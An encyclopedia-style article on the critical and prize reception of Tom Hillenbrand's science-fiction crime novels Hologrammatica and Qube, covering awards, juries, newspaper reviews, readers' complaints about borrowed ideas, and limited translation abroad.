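*Hologrammatica* won a science-fiction prize and a crime prize. *Qube* reached the bestseller list and several shortlists, but its publisher lists no prize for it. National newspapers praised both books, and most people who rated *Hologrammatica* online gave it four or five stars. The most common reservation, which some admirers share, is that Hillenbrand took many of his ideas from earlier science fiction.

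### Prizes, shortlists and rankings

Most of the available information comes from Hillenbrand's publisher, Kiepenheuer & Witsch, which lists the honours but not the juries' reasons. Its list for *Qube* leaves out two results. The novel came second in the 2021 vote for the Kurd Laßwitz Prize, according to *Cena Kurda Lasswitze*, a page on Legie.info, a Czech database of fantasy and science fiction. It was also shortlisted for the sf-Lit Award, according to *2021 sf-Lit Award for Works Published in German Shortlist* (2021) on the American fan site File 770.

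| | *Hologrammatica* | *Qube* |
|---|---|---|
| Won | German Science Fiction Award 2019; Radio Bremen crime prize 2018 | None on the publisher's list |
| Shortlisted | SERAPH 2019, best book | Crime Cologne Award 2020; sf-Lit Award 2021 |
| Ranked | Fourth on the list of best crime novels, April 2018 | Ninth on the same list, April 2020; second in the vote for the Kurd Laßwitz Prize 2021; *Spiegel* bestseller list |

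*Hologrammatica* won the German Science Fiction Award, a prize given by fans. According to Science Fiction Club Deutschland's *The German Science Fiction Award (Information in English)*, a committee of volunteers tries to read all the science fiction published in German and then chooses a novel and a story from the previous year. *Hologrammatica* therefore competed with a whole year's output, including books that no newspaper had reviewed. Each winner receives 1,000 euros and a medal.

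The organisers of the Kurd Laßwitz Preis (2026) ask authors, translators, editors, publishers, artists and specialist journalists who work in the field in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to vote for the winner. The prize carries no money, and there is no award for second place, where *Qube* finished behind Andreas Eschbach's *Eines Menschen Flügel*. Eschbach had also won with *NSA* in 2019, when *Hologrammatica* was eligible. Locus' *2019 Kurd Laßwitz Preis Winners* (2019) lists only the winners, so it does not show whether *Hologrammatica* was nominated. The third novel, *Thanatopia*, came second in 2026 with 129 points, behind Nils Westerboer's *Lyneham* with 204 and ahead of Aiki Mira's *Denial of Service* with 126.

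Fans and professionals often disagree about novels, including Hillenbrand's. His earlier novel *Drohnenland* won the professionals' prize but was only nominated for the fans' award, according to Author Wars' *Drohnenland*. *Hologrammatica*, by contrast, won the fans' award. Locus' *2021 Deutsche Science Fiction Preis Finalists* (2021) lists nine novels, and *Qube* is not among them. Eschbach's novel, which won the professionals' prize, is missing too, so the omission does not look like a snub of Hillenbrand in particular. The fans' committee passed over both of the professionals' favourites but included four novels that the professionals placed lower.

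The SERAPH covers fantasy and horror as well as science fiction. The Phantastische Akademie has awarded it every year since 2012 in cooperation with the Leipzig Book Fair, according to Leipziger Buchmesse's *Nominiertenliste des SERAPH 2025 zeigt die Bandbreite der deutschsprachigen Phantastik* (2025). The academy draws up a longlist, and a jury of about 21 people votes for the shortlist. The jury changes every year and includes editors, journalists, booksellers, translators and some ordinary readers, according to Wikiup's *Seraph Award for Speculative Fiction*.

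Newspaper and radio critics have more say over the crime honours. The monthly list of best crime novels appears in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung* and on the radio station Deutschlandfunk Kultur. The critic Tobias Gohlis founded the list and is its spokesman, according to a note on his *Was waren die zehn besten Kriminalromane des Jahres 2018?*. An earlier version appeared with the weekly *Die Zeit*. KrimiZEIT's *Die 10 besten Krimis des Jahres* names the 2012 jurors, who came from newspapers such as the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and from broadcasters, including Radio Bremen, which gave *Hologrammatica* its crime prize. If the 2018 jury was similar, the two crime honours may reflect the taste of one fairly small circle.

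Hillenbrand was once a section editor at *Spiegel Online*, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Tom Hillenbrand*, but this doesn't affect his books' places on the *Spiegel* list, which ranks books by sales.

### A crime novel for one jury, science fiction for another

*Hologrammatica* succeeded with both crime and science-fiction juries, which suggests that its detective story works in its own right. A crime critic with no interest in uploading could still follow Singh from the biscuit tin to the six passports. The science-fiction committee preferred the book to many other novels about the future. Ingeborg Sperl, in the Viennese newspaper *Der Standard*, thought Hillenbrand had fused the two genres as tightly as he had in *Drohnenland*.

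*Qube* did less well with the crime critics and possibly better with the science-fiction professionals. A plausible reason is that Hillenbrand adds a medieval village and a wizard to a plot that includes the shooting of a journalist. But a book's place on a monthly list also depends on what else came out that spring, and five places are too few to conclude much from.

Being read as crime fiction probably helped both books get newspaper reviews. Six of the nine finalists for the 2021 German Science Fiction Award were self-published or came from small presses, and national papers seldom review such books. Hillenbrand had a large general publisher, which sold his books as thrillers, and a following from his culinary crime series.

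### What the newspapers praised

The publisher advertises the novels with extracts of a sentence or two from each review. Such extracts rarely include critics' reservations or the reasons for their judgments. Even so, these extracts do not all agree.

On the Bavarian radio station Bayern 2, Martina Boette-Sonner called *Hologrammatica* highly philosophical. Gohlis called it "philosophy light", but thought Hillenbrand could reach the level of Philip K. Dick and J. G. Ballard if he carried on like this. The advertising prints Gohlis's verdict twice, once under his own name and once under the name of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung*, so it looks like the view of two critics. Carola Ebeling, in the weekend edition of the *taz*, saw the novel as an unusual story of emancipation. Barbara Heine of the broadcaster NDR said it teaches its readers to look more closely.

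Several critics admired the world more than the plot. Dana Giesecke wrote in *taz.FUTURZWEI*, a magazine about the future, that the setting is what absorbs the reader, and that it will thrill some people and sober others. *Technology Review*'s praise went no further than "solid" science fiction made in Germany.

Reviewing *Qube* in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Bernd Graff described Hillenbrand's future as the present on amphetamines and compared the result to Stanisław Lem, the Polish author of *Solaris*, on speed. Gohlis, now writing in *Die Zeit*, enjoyed the wit and the social and physical detail. He is also the spokesman for the crime list, so his reviews and the two rankings are not fully independent evidence. Dominic Roy of *taz.FUTURZWEI* was less enthusiastic and recommended *Qube* for rainy afternoons.

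### How much did Hillenbrand borrow?

Objections are easier to find among readers. One Goodreads reviewer, who had loved *Drohnenland*, gave *Hologrammatica* a shaky three stars and wrote that Hillenbrand had stolen its best ideas from Dick and from *Red Dwarf*, a British television comedy with a hologram in its crew. Another considered it the best German science-fiction novel of the year so far but listed its probable sources. The quaestor resembles Miles Flint, Kristine Kathryn Rusch's detective on the Moon, who searches for people who disappeared on purpose. The uploaded minds recall Richard Morgan's *Altered Carbon*, the intelligent holograms recall *Star Trek*, and the AI recalls many fictional computers since HAL in *2001*.

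The charge is largely true, and the list could be longer. The everyman suit closely resembles the constantly changing "scramble suit" that an undercover agent wears in Dick's *A Scanner Darkly* (1977). Dick calls the wearer "Everyman", so Hillenbrand seems to be acknowledging the debt in the name. The opening of *Qube* owes something to *Altered Carbon* (2002), in which a rich man returns from a backup without the two days before his death and hires a detective to find his killer. Doyle has lost 38 days and investigates for himself.

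Hillenbrand doesn't hide his borrowings. One reader noticed that Galahad Singh has a brother called Percy and a family firm called Avalon, and concluded that all of *Hologrammatica* is a quest for the Grail, with eternal life as the goal. Kai Spanke of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* praised the novel for sparkling with Hillenbrand's own ideas and other people's, and the publisher quoted this in its advertising.

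How Hillenbrand uses the borrowed parts matters more. Morgan's rich characters can keep moving to new bodies for centuries. Hillenbrand's characters can't do this because of his 21-day rule, and much of both plots follows from that limit. Readers who have met uploading many times before have not seen quite this version, though it may still bore them.

### Explanations, loose ends and serious themes

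Readers disagree about whether Hillenbrand explains too much. One enjoyed the first half of *Hologrammatica*, while Singh is still searching, much more than the second, where the discoveries felt staged and the author felt like an *Erklärbär* ("explaining bear"), a mocking German word for someone too eager to explain. She also noticed some stock James Bond moments. Another reader used the same word to say that Hillenbrand avoids over-explaining, and she liked having to work out the year 2088 step by step.

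They may have different parts of the book in mind. In the opening chapters, Singh mentions things in passing, and a reader can miss half of them and still follow the story. But the solution to the mystery depends on encryption, uploading and an AI, so Hillenbrand has to explain all three. A third reader, by contrast, found much of the plot obvious.

The complaint about loose ends is mainly about Singh's father. The reader who disliked the explanations asked why Hillenbrand put so much effort into a character who then fades away, and hoped the sequel would answer this. *Qube* turned to Fran Bittner instead, and the father reappears in the prologue of *Thanatopia*. Other readers liked the open ending, and Henry Lübberstedt of the magazine *stern* thought it would be a pity if there were no sequel. Hillenbrand seems to have planned a series, but that doesn't help readers who expect a 560-page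 novel to tell a complete story.

The harshest objection came from the reviewer who gave three stars. She complained that Hillenbrand gives only a paragraph here and there, or a shallow thought from Singh, to surveillance, the wish to be someone else, and the way people treat AI as a god while rejecting religion. She thought he was hoping for a call from Marvel about the film rights. She also objected to a burglary through a cellar window in Florida, where most houses have no cellar because the ground is too wet. But the reader who used translation software admired the lightness she disliked. That reader was tired of novels that preach and was glad that Hillenbrand lets people draw their own conclusions.

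Hillenbrand leaves one question open and drops another. Doyle's operation gives the reader everything needed to wonder who has just died. But the professor in Doyle's film never gets to defend Æther, so the reader cannot weigh the argument for it.

On 18 November 2026, *Hologrammatica* had an average rating of 4.25 out of five stars on Goodreads, from 1,549 ratings. About 85 per cent were four or five stars, and only 50 were one or two. These ratings come from people who chose to read a long science-fiction thriller and then rated it, so they are a poor guide to what other readers would think of it.

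### Outside the German-speaking countries

The publisher lists only one foreign sale, the Russian rights to *Hologrammatica*, so few people can read the novels in another language. This is odd, because Hillenbrand's *Drohnenland* came out in English and his crime novels have appeared in several languages.

The thriller writer Sebastian Fitzek and the crime festival Mord am Hellweg founded the Viktor Crime Award for authors who deserve an international breakthrough. Hillenbrand was one of ten authors on its first longlist, but Fitzek did not name the book in his announcement. The German website sf-Lit, whose shortlist is open to translations, listed *Qube* alongside two international successes, Blake Crouch's *Recursion* and Simon Stålenhag's *Tales from the Loop*.

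The novels have received some scholarly attention. Henderson, who teaches at Boise State University in Idaho, wrote a chapter about them in English. One Goodreads reader used translation software to read *Hologrammatica* after a German-speaking friend joked that he would reread a novel from Martha Wells's *Murderbot* series only if someone learned German and read Hillenbrand first. Her e-reader blocked the copying as suspected piracy, and with another format she could copy only 1,500 characters at a time. She finished all 560 pages, gave the book five stars and could not understand why nobody had translated it.
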